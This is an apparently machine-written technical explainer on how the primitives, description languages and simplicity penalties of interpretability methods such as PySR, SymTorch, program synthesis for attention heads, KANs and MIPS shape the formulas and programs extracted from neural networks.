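# How primitives, program languages and simplicity penalties shape the algorithms extracted from neural networks

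## Extracting an algorithm from a network as a search

Mechanism extraction means producing a readable description of the computation that a trained neural network, or part of one, performs. The description can be a formula, a program or a sentence. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The trained network may add numbers or complete sentences quite well, but the only record of its method is its weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

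Most attempts to extract an algorithm from a network amount to a search. Researchers choose a language for describing algorithms, generate candidates in it, compare each candidate with the network and keep the best. The result therefore depends on the language as well as the network.

### The four steps

The procedure is much the same whether the candidates are formulas or programs:

1. Run the network on sample inputs, and record what goes into the component under study and what comes out of it. The component may be a single neuron, a layer or the whole network.
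2. Propose candidate descriptions in the chosen language.
3. Score each candidate for length and for fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the component.
4. Return the candidate with the best score.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, carry out these steps with formulas. Their software wraps a component of a network, records its inputs and outputs, and passes the data to PySR, a program for symbolic regression (searching for a formula that uses a chosen set of operators and fits the data). PySR keeps several populations of formulas. It picks winners from small random groups, then changes, adds or removes a piece of a winner or swaps pieces between two winners. From time to time it simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants.

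In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use Python programs instead. They study attention heads, the components of a transformer language model that determine how much weight each token (a word or word fragment) gives to the tokens it may draw on. For a sentence of n tokens, a head outputs an n-by-n table of weights, which a candidate program must reproduce from the text alone. Hayes and colleagues recorded these tables on a collection of simple stories, summarised the largest weights in a prompt, and had a language model write the programs. Each program's fidelity is the overlap between its table and the real one, calculated by summing the smaller of the two weights over all cells and dividing by the sum of the larger, so identical tables score 1. The language model then revised the best candidate once, using examples of its best and worst predictions.

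A primitive is an operation built into the description language, such as addition, XOR or "attend to the previous token". A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language made for one kind of task, with a fixed set of primitives and rules for combining them. The hypothesis space is the set of all descriptions that a language and a length limit allow. PySR's hypothesis space is every formula up to a certain size over the listed operators. Python's is enormous, and in practice the search is limited to what the language model is likely to write.

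### Fidelity and causal replacement

An extracted description can closely match recorded data and still have errors that matter to the rest of the network. Causal replacement tests for this by putting the description in place of the part of the network it describes, running the network, and measuring how its behaviour changes. Hayes and colleagues replaced the weight tables of attention heads with tables computed by their programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They then measured perplexity (how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better) and accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, and the benchmark scores held up until 30–40% of heads were replaced.

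Those numbers need a comparison, because some heads do very little. Hayes and colleagues therefore also tested deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the benchmarks, they gave nearly the same results until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Their explanation is that the heads programs match best are largely ones the model could do without. A small loss in performance after replacing a head with a program is therefore evidence for the program only to the extent that deleting the head would have caused a larger one.

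### The score

Most methods, whatever their details, come close to minimising one quantity. The returned program p* is

p* = the program p in L with the smallest error(p) + λ · length(p)

where L is the language, error(p) measures the failure of fidelity, length(p) counts symbols or bits, and λ sets the price of each extra unit of length. Without the second term, a search in a rich enough language could return a table of all the recorded examples, which has no error and explains nothing. With λ too high it returns something trivial, such as a constant. Information theorists read the two terms as a two-part code, with some bits for the explanation and some for what it leaves unexplained.

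The unit used to measure length is also part of the language. PySR counts the nodes of a formula drawn as a tree, so x·y has three nodes, the multiplication and its two variables. Tan and colleagues' default settings count a sine or an exponential as three units, so x·y + sin(x) has six nodes but a length of eight.

Many tools return a Pareto front instead of fixing λ beforehand. The front contains the descriptions for which no other is both shorter and more accurate. Any positive λ selects a member of the front, but some members are not selected by any λ. Suppose the front holds formulas of length 1, 5 and 9 with errors 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The middle one beats the shortest only if λ is below 0.025 and beats the longest only if λ is above 0.075, so no λ selects it. By default, PySR instead picks the formula on the front at which the logarithm of the error falls most steeply per unit of added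 complexity, so it can return a different algorithm from the same search than a fixed λ would.

### Three ways a language decides the result

The plainest limit is on what the language can express. Tan and colleagues' default operators are addition, multiplication, reciprocal, sine and exponential. Every formula built from these is smooth wherever it has a value. Many networks use as their nonlinear function the ReLU, max(0, x), which has a corner at zero. No formula in the default language equals it, so a search there can only return a smooth imitation, and more data will not help. (Users can add operators, which removes the problem for anyone who has noticed it.)

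The language also affects how long an expression is. The same default set has no subtraction, so x − y, which would take three nodes with a minus sign, takes five as x + (−1)·y. The two extra nodes are harmless in a small formula, but the search penalizes them every time a difference occurs, so a candidate with many differences can lose to a less accurate one with none.

The result also depends on what the search can reach within its budget. A language may contain a short, correct description that the search never finds. Tan and colleagues give an example from simulated particles, where the acceleration of a particle is a function a of a sum, over the other particles, of a function b. If there are N candidate formulas for each function, a search on the raw data has to consider N² pairs. If a network computes a and b in separate parts, the search can fit each on its own and consider only 2N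 candidates. With a million formulas for each, that is two million candidates instead of a trillion. Symbolic regression failed to recover the forces between the particles from the raw data but succeeded on the part of the network that computes b, though the language could express the answer in both cases.

The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues show the same limit. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best-fitting program in their collection was one that the language model had written for a different head. Python could therefore express a better program for each of these heads than the search aimed at that head had found.

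### An example: the parity of n bits

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, it is XOR. Suppose a network component computes the parity of ten bits perfectly, and the only open question is how long its description will be.

If XOR is a primitive, the parity of n bits can be written with n − 1 operators. For ten bits, the description is x₁ XOR x₂ XOR … XOR x₁₀, which has nine operators. This is the minimum, because combining ten bits takes at least nine two-input operators.

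If the language has no XOR and allows only an OR of clauses, each an AND of literals (a bit or its negation), the parity of two bits becomes (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂). *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) gives a short proof that parity is the worst case for this form. If a clause left out some bit, it would be true of two inputs that differ only in that bit. But flipping one bit always flips the parity, so the formula would be wrong on one of them. Every clause must therefore mention all n bits, which makes it true of exactly one input. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs with odd parity, so the formula needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses of n literals each. For ten bits that is 512 clauses, compared with nine XORs. The extraction system in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) starts from this form for every Boolean function, and adds a formula in the number of ones when the order of the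 bits makes no difference.

The absence of XOR is only part of the reason. AND, OR and NOT can build XOR as (u OR v) AND NOT (u AND v), which takes three two-input gates and a NOT. If the language lets a program name an intermediate result and reuse it, the program can compute the XOR of the first two bits, combine that with the third, and so on. This takes 3(n − 1) gates, not counting NOTs, or 27 for ten bits. If NOTs count, it takes four gates per XOR, or 36 for ten bits. Schnorr proved that no circuit uses fewer than 3(n − 1) gates when NOTs are free, a theorem that *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) revisits. The proof fixes one input bit, which removes at least three gates and leaves a circuit for the parity of the remaining bits or its negation, and repeats this until one bit is left. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025) add in *Simple Circuit Extensions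 for XOR in PTIME* that every smallest circuit is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each computing an XOR of two values or its negation, so the shortest program in a language without XOR builds XOR repeatedly.

In an intermediate case, formulas may nest to any depth but cannot name a result to reuse it, so both arguments of each XOR must be written out twice. Computing the XOR of n bits by repeatedly splitting them in half then takes about n² literals, or 112 for ten bits.

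| Language | Two-input operators (NOT free) | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| XOR as a primitive | n − 1 | 9 |
| AND, OR, NOT, with named and reusable results | 3(n − 1) | 27 |
| AND, OR, NOT, nested without names | about n² | 111 |
| OR of AND-clauses | n·2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 | 5,119 |

The last three languages have the same primitives and differ only in how they combine them, yet the length varies by a factor of nearly 200. Which algorithms count as simple for an extraction method therefore depends as much on the rules for combining operators as on the operators themselves.

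Suppose the search minimizes error plus λ times length, where error is the share of the 1,024 inputs that a program gets wrong, length is its number of two-input operators, and λ is 0.01. The program "always answer 0" is wrong half the time and has no operators, so it scores 0.5. Parity written with XOR takes nine operators and scores 0.09. No program scores lower, because one with fewer than nine operators ignores at least one bit and is wrong on exactly half of the inputs. Parity scores 1.11 as a nested formula without names and 51.19 as an OR of clauses. In both of these languages the constant program scores better than the correct one, so the search returns a program that does not compute parity, even though the network component computes it without error.

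Parity also shows why including every primitive that might be useful doesn't solve the problem. If XOR is the only operator, about one in 2,756 of the nine-operator expressions over ten bits uses every bit once and is therefore correct, so random guessing would soon find one. If AND and OR are also available, all nine operators must also be XOR, and the proportion drops to one in 54 million. A search that builds on partly correct candidates would normally do better than guessing, but it gets little help here because an expression that omits even one bit does no better than a constant.

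### Why the best candidate can mislead

These details matter because a search returns its best candidate whether or not the language contains a good one, and that candidate can look convincing even when it is wrong or partial. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave to arithmetic questions. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the plain formula x₀·x₁ was on the Pareto front, but the selection rule preferred x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))). They take this to mean that the model mostly multiplies correctly and makes some systematic errors, which seems right. But the search could describe those errors only with the operators it had, which included sine and reciprocal, and a different set might well have produced a different-looking correction for the same mistakes. The selection rule's preference for this formula is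 therefore not good evidence that the model computes the sine of x₀ when it multiplies.

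## Operator libraries in symbolic regression

Sine appeared in the formula for Llama's multiplication errors because it was in the operator library, the list of operators that the search could use. The language of symbolic regression consists of this library, the input variables, the constants and the complexity assigned to each piece. PySR users choose the library before the search starts.

### How PySR searches

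Several steps of the evolutionary search outlined earlier involve chance. PySR compares formulas, usually two at a time, on a fitness score that combines accuracy and length. The fittest wins with a set probability. If it loses, the next fittest has the same chance, so a worse formula sometimes wins. PySR then alters a copy of the winner's tree, for example by turning × into + or by swapping a branch with the next fittest formula, and accepts the result with a probability that depends on its fitness. At intervals it simplifies the formulas, adjusts their constants and moves some of them to another population.

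Adjusting the constants is important because a candidate with the right shape can still have a large error. If the data follow 3.7·x², for example, 1·x² can lose to a worse shape whose constants happen to fit better. Once PySR changes the 1 to 3.7, the right shape wins easily.

PySR's default rule for picking one formula from the Pareto front, the steepest fall in log error per unit of length, amounts to giving each formula j a score against the next shorter one:

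score = −log(error of j / error of j−1) / (length of j − length of j−1)

Tan and colleagues report the full front for one search on data from a simulated inverse-square force. The error is 0.0513 at length 14, 0.0260 at 16, 0.0128 at 18 and 0.0125 at 20. The last three lengths therefore score 0.34, 0.35 and 0.01, and the rule picks length 18. Apart from constants, that formula is m₂·(Δx + 0.59·Δy)/r³, where m₂ is the mass of the other particle, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations, and r is the distance. It has the form of the true law. The length-16 formula, which scored only 0.01 lower, gives Δx and Δy equal weight. A fixed penalty λ per unit of length would pick the length-18 formula for any λ between about 0.00015 and 0.0045, and the constant 0.08 for any larger λ.

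### How the space grows with the library

The number of possible trees follows from a short recurrence. Suppose there are v choices for a leaf (the variables, plus one placeholder for a constant), u operators that take one input and b that take two. A tree of n nodes has either a one-input operator on top of a tree of n − 1 nodes, or a two-input operator on top of two trees that share n − 1 nodes between them. So the number of trees T(n) is

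T(1) = v, and T(n) = u·T(n−1) + b·[T(1)·T(n−2) + T(2)·T(n−3) + … + T(n−2)·T(1)]

With two variables and a constant, v is 3, and the counts are:

| Library | Trees with 5 nodes | Trees with 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| +, × | 216 | 54,432 |
| +, −, ×, ÷ | 864 | 870,912 |
| +, −, ×, ÷, exp, sin, cos | 3,051 | 13,056,147 |
| the same with log and square root | 8,139 | 73,736,787 |

These counts include every way of writing a formula, so x + y and y + x are separate trees. For long formulas, each extra node multiplies the count by about u + 2√(b·v), which is 9.9 for the seven-operator library and 11.9 for the nine-operator library. The two extra operators make the space nearly six times as large at 9 nodes and over 200 times as large at 29. Extra variables also enlarge the space. Going from three choices of leaf to eight multiplies the number of nine-node trees over +, −, × and ÷ by 135.

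PySR does not try every tree, so its running time need not grow at this rate. But a search of fixed length covers a smaller share of a larger space, and correct formulas become rarer in that space, as they did for parity.

A compromise between including an operator and leaving it out is to count it as more than one unit of length. If every node counted as one unit, Tan and colleagues' default library of five operators would allow 2,482,731 expressions of length 9 over the same three leaves. Counting each sine or exponential as three units, as they do, reduces this to 176,439. The search can still find formulas with sines, but it reaches them later.

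### Force laws from graph networks

In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated particles, then fitted formulas to one part of each network and recovered known force laws. According to Tan and colleagues, the method also produced a new formula for the excess density of dark matter halos, which outperformed hand-designed models. Tan and colleagues' software, SymTorch, extends this work.

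The structure of a graph network suits particles. A small network takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second small network turns the sum into an acceleration. This structure limits what the messages can be. The second network has to turn one message into one force when a particle has one neighbour, and the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces when it has several. Only a function that is linear in the message does both. If the message also has as many numbers as the force has components, the function can be inverted, so each message must be a linear transformation of the true force.

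Tan and colleagues simulated four forces: one between electric charges, one from springs, and two repulsive forces that fall as 1/r and 1/r². PySR could use +, −, × and the reciprocal, each counted as one unit of complexity, and exponential and logarithm, each counted as three, up to a total of 25. The simulations were in two dimensions, so there were two messages to fit per force, or eight in all. When the network's messages had 100 numbers, fitting the two most important ones gave the correct form in four of the eight cases. Limiting the messages to two numbers, or pruning them to two during training, gave the correct form in all eight, though some formulas had a small stray constant or included only one of the two directions. Prediction accuracy did not indicate which networks would give correct formulas. On the charge data, the network with 100-number messages predicted slightly better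 than the other two (a mean error of 18.2 against 19.1 and 19.4), but neither of its formulas was correct.

The inputs also affected which laws PySR could express. Tan and colleagues gave it the separations Δx and Δy and the distance r. Computing r from Δx and Δy requires a square root, which was not in the library. The square root of u can be written as exp(½·log(u)), but the settings allowed only a single symbol inside either function, which rules out u = Δx² + Δy². Three of the four laws contain an odd power of r, so the search could write them exactly only because r was supplied as an input.

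A network that computes each part separately also reduces the search, as the earlier comparison of N² candidates with 2N showed. The formulas are shorter too. Each simulation had four particles, so the acceleration of one is a sum of three forces. PySR's trees cannot define a function and reuse it, so a formula for the acceleration has to write the force out three times. At 18 units per force, plus two additions, that comes to 56 units, more than twice the limit. The graph network avoids this repetition because it applies the same small network to every pair and adds the results itself. Networks without such a division may give much less consistent results. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on planetary orbits yielded a different force law for each sample.

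The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces still omit one part of the true law, the mass of the particle that feels the force. Tan and colleagues explain that the first network can learn accelerations instead of forces, with the second network passing on the total, and the predictions are the same either way. The formulas reflect how the networks happened to split the calculation, which differs from the textbook split.

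### Input coordinates as vocabulary

The distance r was a primitive that came in through the choice of variables. Tan and colleagues' experiment with the Lorenz system shows what happens when the network chooses the variables. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic:

ẋ = 10·(y − x), ẏ = x·(28 − z) − y, ż = x·y − 2.7·z

Tan and colleagues simulated it and spread the three values over ten by a random linear map. They then trained a model on the ten. A linear layer compressed them back to three, a small network predicted the rates of change of those three, and the reverse of the linear layer turned the result back into ten. PySR, with only +, − and × allowed, fitted formulas to the small network. The first was

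(−0.14·x₂ + 11.59)·(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82·x₁ + 4.16)·(0.50·x₂ + 0.61·x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

As printed, the three formulas have 29, 23 and 29 nodes. The true equations have 5, 7 and 7.

Much of this comes from the coordinates. Training did not require the linear layer to recover the original x, y and z, so it learned some mixture of them, and mixing them makes short formulas long. For instance, if u = x + y and v = x − y, the product x·y becomes (u² − v²)/4. An equation that is simple in one set of variables may need every available term in another, even though both sets hold the same information.

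The coordinates cannot explain everything, though. The Lorenz equations have no terms above second degree, and a linear change of coordinates cannot introduce any. But two of the three fitted formulas have such terms when multiplied out, including x₁·x₂² in the second. These terms must come from errors in the network or in the fit, and Tan and colleagues say that the network failed to capture the dynamics exactly.

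The formulas also show that a good model of a system may not be a good description of the network it was extracted from. They had nearly twice the network's error on the trajectory that the network had learned from, but much less error than the network when averaged over 200 new trajectories. The lower error is useful for predicting the Lorenz system, but it counts against the formulas as an account of the network's mechanism, because a formula that does much better than the network on new inputs is computing something different there.

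### Three kinds of library

PySR's library is a list of operators that it can combine into any tree up to the length limit. SINDy, an older method for finding the equations of a changing system, uses a library of complete terms. For the Lorenz system these could be the constant 1, the variables x, y and z, and their six squares and products. Each equation is a weighted sum of the ten terms, and the method looks for weights that fit the data, with as many of them as possible equal to zero. This is much easier than searching over trees, because the weights only multiply fixed terms.

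A SINDy formula can only add up weighted terms from its list. A weight on sin(t) changes the height of the wave but not its frequency, so SINDy cannot produce sin(2.1·t) unless someone has listed that exact term. The method also depends on good coordinates. The Lorenz equations use 7 of the 30 possible weights in their original variables, but they may use all 30 when the variables are mixed, which leaves no zeros to find. PySR's users have to list operators but not terms, so when Tan and colleagues describe it as needing no library in advance, unlike SINDy, this is true only of terms.

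In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own one-variable curve to its input, where an ordinary network would multiply the input by a weight, and each unit adds up the results. To get a formula, one can replace each curve with an operator g from a library, in the form a·g(b·x + c) + d, where the four constants stretch and shift the operator. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 operators, including powers of x up to the fifth, inverse powers, roots, logarithm, exponential, trigonometric functions and their inverses, absolute value and a bell curve.

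The usual procedure fits every operator to each of the KAN's curves separately and keeps the best match. Sovrano and colleagues point out that after stretching and shifting, several operators may match a curve about equally well over the range of the data. For example, on inputs from −1 to 1, the function 200·(1 − cos(0.1·x)) differs from x² by less than 0.001, and a slower cosine comes even closer. Sine, tanh, arctangent and exponential can all approximate a straight line, since a small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The KAN's curve is only an approximation, so tiny differences in fit are weak evidence for which operator is right.

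Sovrano and colleagues turned off the simplicity penalty because it would settle such ties. They argue that simplicity scores depend on the chosen library and on how a formula is written, and could steer the method toward an operator that scores as simpler but is wrong. Instead, they put each candidate into the network, train the whole network briefly, and keep the operator that gives the lowest overall error. This takes 25 trials of 100 training steps for every connection.

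They tested this on ten physics formulas while varying the network's width, the strength of its regularisation and the number of pruning rounds. Versions of the trial method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten. In the clearest case, the median fell from 9.49 to 0.021. On the other three, matching each curve separately did best, but only when the network used a different type of curve. Sovrano and colleagues also say that a library of 25 operators makes selection substantially harder, which seems likely given how many operators look alike. But every run used the same 25, so the experiment did not test the effect of library size. It also measured prediction error, not whether the methods found the correct operators.

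### When the right operator is missing

Suppose that a network computes sin(x), that the recorded inputs lie between −π and π, and that the library has only + and ×. The search can then write nothing but polynomials. The table gives the polynomials with the smallest squared error on that range:

| Formula | Nodes | Typical error from −π to π | Value at x = 2π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.304·x | 3 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
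| up to x³ | 9 | 0.066 | −17.8 |
| up to x⁵ | 15 | 0.0043 | 23.0 |
| up to x⁷ | 21 | 0.00016 | −13.6 |
| sin(x), if allowed | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Within the range, the longer polynomials are very accurate. At 2π, where the sine is 0, every polynomial in the table is wrong, and the three that are accurate within the range are off by more than 13. Recording more inputs from the same range would not reveal these errors.

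In the force-law search, the error stopped falling once the formula had the right form. Here it keeps falling, and each new power reduces it by a larger factor than the one before. If these polynomials made up the front, PySR's rule would score the last three at 0.32, 0.46 and 0.55 and pick the longest one allowed. A front that never levels off is a reason to suspect that the library lacks a needed operator, although an irregular function can produce the same pattern.

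When researchers already know the answer, they can choose an operator library to suit it. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to networks trained on three physical systems and recovered the right form for all three. For two of them, a travelling wave and a damped oscillation, whose true solutions both contain a cosine, they added cosine to the default operators. Researchers can't choose operators as confidently when they don't know what a network computes.

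The length limit can remove part of an answer in the same way. For the oscillation, Tan and colleagues report the formula of length 13, e^(−2.000·t)·cos(−19.625·t). The true solution also has a small phase shift inside the cosine, which the search did not recover. By their count, this formula already uses all 13 units, and a phase shift would add two more.

Operators are sometimes left out for practical reasons. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026), a network learns the behaviour of a simulated levitating magnet, and PySR's underlying search engine turns the network into formulas. An optimiser then uses the formulas to look for control signals that make the magnet break its specification. Kötz and colleagues left out logarithm and square root because the optimiser might crash if it tried values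 where they are undefined, although they kept division, which is undefined at zero. Leaving out the square root was reasonable for this purpose, but it means that no square root can appear in the formulas, whatever the network computes.

Kötz and colleagues also changed the rule for picking a formula from the Pareto front. The formula that best matched the network's rates of change had length 30. They instead chose one of length 23 because, when they simulated the magnet's whole path, it came closer to the recorded one.

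### Formulas the search cannot reach

A rich library guarantees that a formula can be expressed, but not that a search will find it. Gupta (2026) studied this gap in *Why Architecture Choice Matters in Symbolic Regression*, using a single operator, eml(a, b) = eᵃ − ln b. With the constant 1 and the variables, this operator can build every elementary function. For example, eˣ is eml(x, 1), and ln x is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)).

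Gupta's method fixes a tree of such operators, gives each position weights over its possible inputs, and trains the weights by gradient descent until each position selects one. Three versions of the tree differed only in where the variables could enter. In the first, x could enter at any operator and y only at the bottom. In the second, both variables could enter only at the bottom. In the third, both could also enter at the top. All three could express every target formula, and the first could express everything the second could.

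Across more than 12,700 training runs, recovery depended heavily on which tree was paired with which target formula. The first tree recovered one formula in all 64 attempts, while the second recovered it 17% of the time. On another formula, the first tree failed in all 64 attempts and the second succeeded 99.6% of the time. No tree recovered a formula with two full branches at the top in 3,776 attempts. When Gupta replaced eml with a similar operator, sinh(a) − arctan(b), the first tree failed on the shape it had always recovered with eml, and always recovered a shape on which it had always failed.

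Gupta suggests that one of the variables receives too little training signal. In most of the cases measured with the first tree, it succeeded when y received a stronger signal than x and failed when the signal was weaker. In one exception, x had the stronger signal and the tree succeeded every time, and Gupta presents the pattern only as a correlation. The trees had just three levels, and PySR does not use gradient descent to choose its operators, so the percentages are not evidence of how PySR would perform. The result shows that adding options to a language can make a formula harder to find even when the language could already express it.

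### Networks that do not fit the vocabulary

The networks discussed so far mostly compute something that has a short formula, but many networks probably don't. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that ordinary networks learn accurate but irregular functions, while symbolic regression prefers short and smooth ones, so the formula cannot match the network closely. On Californian house-price data, an ordinary network had an R² (a measure of predictive accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77, while a formula fitted directly to the data had 0.43. The network's output was also about 55 times as sensitive to small changes in the input as the formula's.

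Their remedy was to penalize this sensitivity during training and then fit formulas to the smoother network, using only +, −, × and ÷. Across 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each, the formulas' R² rose by 0.053 on average. Five datasets gained more than 0.05, including one that rose from 0.11 to 0.33. The method produces better formulas, though the gain is usually small. It is less useful for understanding a given network, because the formula describes one that was trained to be easier to describe. The main experiments also used the same four operators throughout, and these can only approximate the corners of the networks' ReLU functions. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the operator library rather than from the networks' irregularity.

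Size is a further problem in language models. Between its attention steps, a transformer has layers called MLPs that process each token separately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each MLP has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, far too many variables for symbolic regression. Tan and colleagues first reduced the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs. To separate the error caused by compression from the error caused by the formulas, they also ran the original MLP with its inputs and outputs compressed in the same way.

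Compression caused most of the rise in perplexity in most layers. For the layer that mattered least, compression alone raised the model's perplexity by 0.451 from a starting value of 10.79, and the formulas raised it by 0.444. The two figures differed by 0.21 or less in 25 of the 28 layers. The largest exception was the second layer, where compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982. Tan and colleagues conclude that dimensionality reduction is the main limit. The choice of 32 input and 8 output directions mattered more than the choice of operators, much as the choice of coordinates did for the Lorenz system.

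It is less clear how well the formulas describe these layers. Deleting the least important layer raised perplexity by 0.565, so the formulas prevented only about a fifth of the damage. With seven layers replaced, perplexity rose by 6.4 with the formulas, 9.3 with deletion and 10.1 with compression alone. Compression alone did more damage than deletion, so its error can't be a fixed amount to which the formulas add their own, and subtracting one figure from another does not isolate the error of the formulas. The comparison also uses the same 8 output directions throughout, so a close match between formula and MLP is no evidence of what the layer computes in the directions that compression discarded.

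## Programs over bits and integers from recurrent networks

The formulas that PySR returns have no memory, so they are a poor fit for a network that carries something forward as it reads, such as the carry in a long addition. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) work this way. An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at every step:

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i)

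Here x_i is the i-th input, h_i is the hidden state after reading it, y_i is the output, and f and g are small ordinary networks. Michaud and colleagues built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) to train RNNs on simple tasks and turn them into Python programs.

### What MIPS can write

MIPS restricts the answer at every stage. It first looks for the smallest RNN that learns the task, so the preference for simplicity acts on the network before there is any program. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form and groups the hidden states into clusters. The clusters must make sense either as strings of bits or as points on an integer lattice (a regular grid, possibly slanted and with gaps). Once every hidden state is a tuple of bits or integers, f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for formulas that reproduce them:

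| Values in the table | Formulas MIPS can return |
|---|---|
| Bits | An OR of AND-clauses, or a condition on the number of ones if the order of the bits makes no difference |
| Integers, linear rule | A sum of variables with whole-number coefficients, plus a constant |
| Integers, any other rule | A formula of at most six symbols, using ten operators |

The ten operators are a selection from AI Feynman, an earlier symbolic regression program. Four take two inputs: addition, subtraction, multiplication and remainder. Six take one input: add 1, subtract 1, negate, absolute value, H, and D, which gives 1 for an input of 0 and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues do not define H, but it is probably the Heaviside step function, which gives 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With two variables and one constant, these operators allow about 141,000 formulas of up to six symbols, few enough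 to try them all, but 1.8 billion formulas of exactly ten symbols.

MIPS then puts the formulas into a fixed template that sets starting values, goes through the input list once, updates the variables at each step and records an output. Michaud and colleagues point out that programs with loops are in principle Turing-complete (able to compute anything a computer can), but a single pass over a list of 10 or 20 items is far more limited.

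The integer search accepts only formulas that match 100 data points exactly, whereas PySR trades accuracy against length. If no formula matches, MIPS inserts the formula "a" as a placeholder so that the program will run. The result is then plainly wrong, so the failure is easier to notice than it would be with a nearly correct formula.

### Binary addition

The RNN that adds two binary numbers reads one bit of each number per step, starting with the lowest, and its hidden state has two numbers. Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states and found four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. Four clusters can stand for two bits, a and b. With four states and four possible pairs of input bits, the table for f has 16 rows. If c and d are the two input bits, the program that MIPS returned is

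new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

output = new a

So b is the carry, and the program does ordinary column-by-column addition. To add 3 and 1, it reads the bit pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), starting from the lowest bit. It outputs 0 and carries 1 for each of the first two pairs, then outputs 1 for the last, which gives 0, 0, 1, or 4. Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved it correct for all ten-bit inputs, including those the network was not trained on.

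The adder's program is short because the vocabulary suits both of its rules. The carry depends only on how many of the three bits are 1, and the sum bit is their parity, which the printed programs can write with XOR. MIPS cannot combine these two forms. One benchmark task keeps a running total, modulo 2, of the products of two input bits, for which the natural rule is a XOR (b AND c). This rule is neither a parity nor a count, so MIPS returned an OR of four clauses with three literals each.

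The program for bitwise AND is longer than it needs to be. It keeps two bits, and the rule for one of them has six clauses and 24 literals, but the output is always c AND d. The four hidden states differ only in their current output, so one bit would have been enough. For bitwise OR, MIPS returned a program with a single bit and the rule b + c > 0, although the two RNNs were the same size. A long program is therefore weak evidence of a complicated algorithm, because the clusters that MIPS finds can reflect differences that never affect the output.

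### The cost of labelling the clusters

Nothing in the network determines which cluster should be 00 and which 01, so MIPS tries every assignment of bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The assignment can greatly affect the program's length. If b in the adder stood for "the output and the carry differ" instead of the carry, the four clusters would be the same, but the rule for b would depend on all four bits and need twelve clauses of four literals.

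For b bits there are 2^b clusters and (2^b)! assignments, which comes to 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 2 × 10¹³ for four. At a million assignments per second, four bits would take about eight months. This may be why MIPS found programs for the parity of the last two and last three bits, but not the last four. A network for the last four must store the latest three bits and the current answer, which makes 16 clusters. Michaud and colleagues do not explain the failure, but the network was not obviously poorly trained, since its error was lower than that of the network for the last three bits.

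MIPS needs labels for the clusters only because it produces formulas. An older approach turns the clusters directly into a finite automaton, which is a list of states with the next state for each possible input. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces this method to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and builds on it, choosing the most common transition for each cluster and input and splitting clusters whose transitions conflict. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a similar automaton for an RNN that computes running parity, merging states once the network's hidden activations no longer distinguish them. An automaton has no arithmetic, so it needs about 1,000 states to track a running total that can reach 1,000, where MIPS needs one addition. But an automaton can compute a running sum modulo 7 with seven states, a task on which MIPS failed.

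### Integers and the choice of coordinates

When hidden states encode integers, MIPS has to work out which ones. If a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5·k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. In more dimensions, MIPS does the same with the areas or volumes of the cells of the lattice the states lie on. Real hidden states are noisy, so it tries many tolerances and keeps the lattice with the smallest description length, which is the total number of bits needed to write the integers and the remaining errors.

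The grid's origin and direction are arbitrary, which affects the extracted programs. For a running total, MIPS returned a program that starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable.

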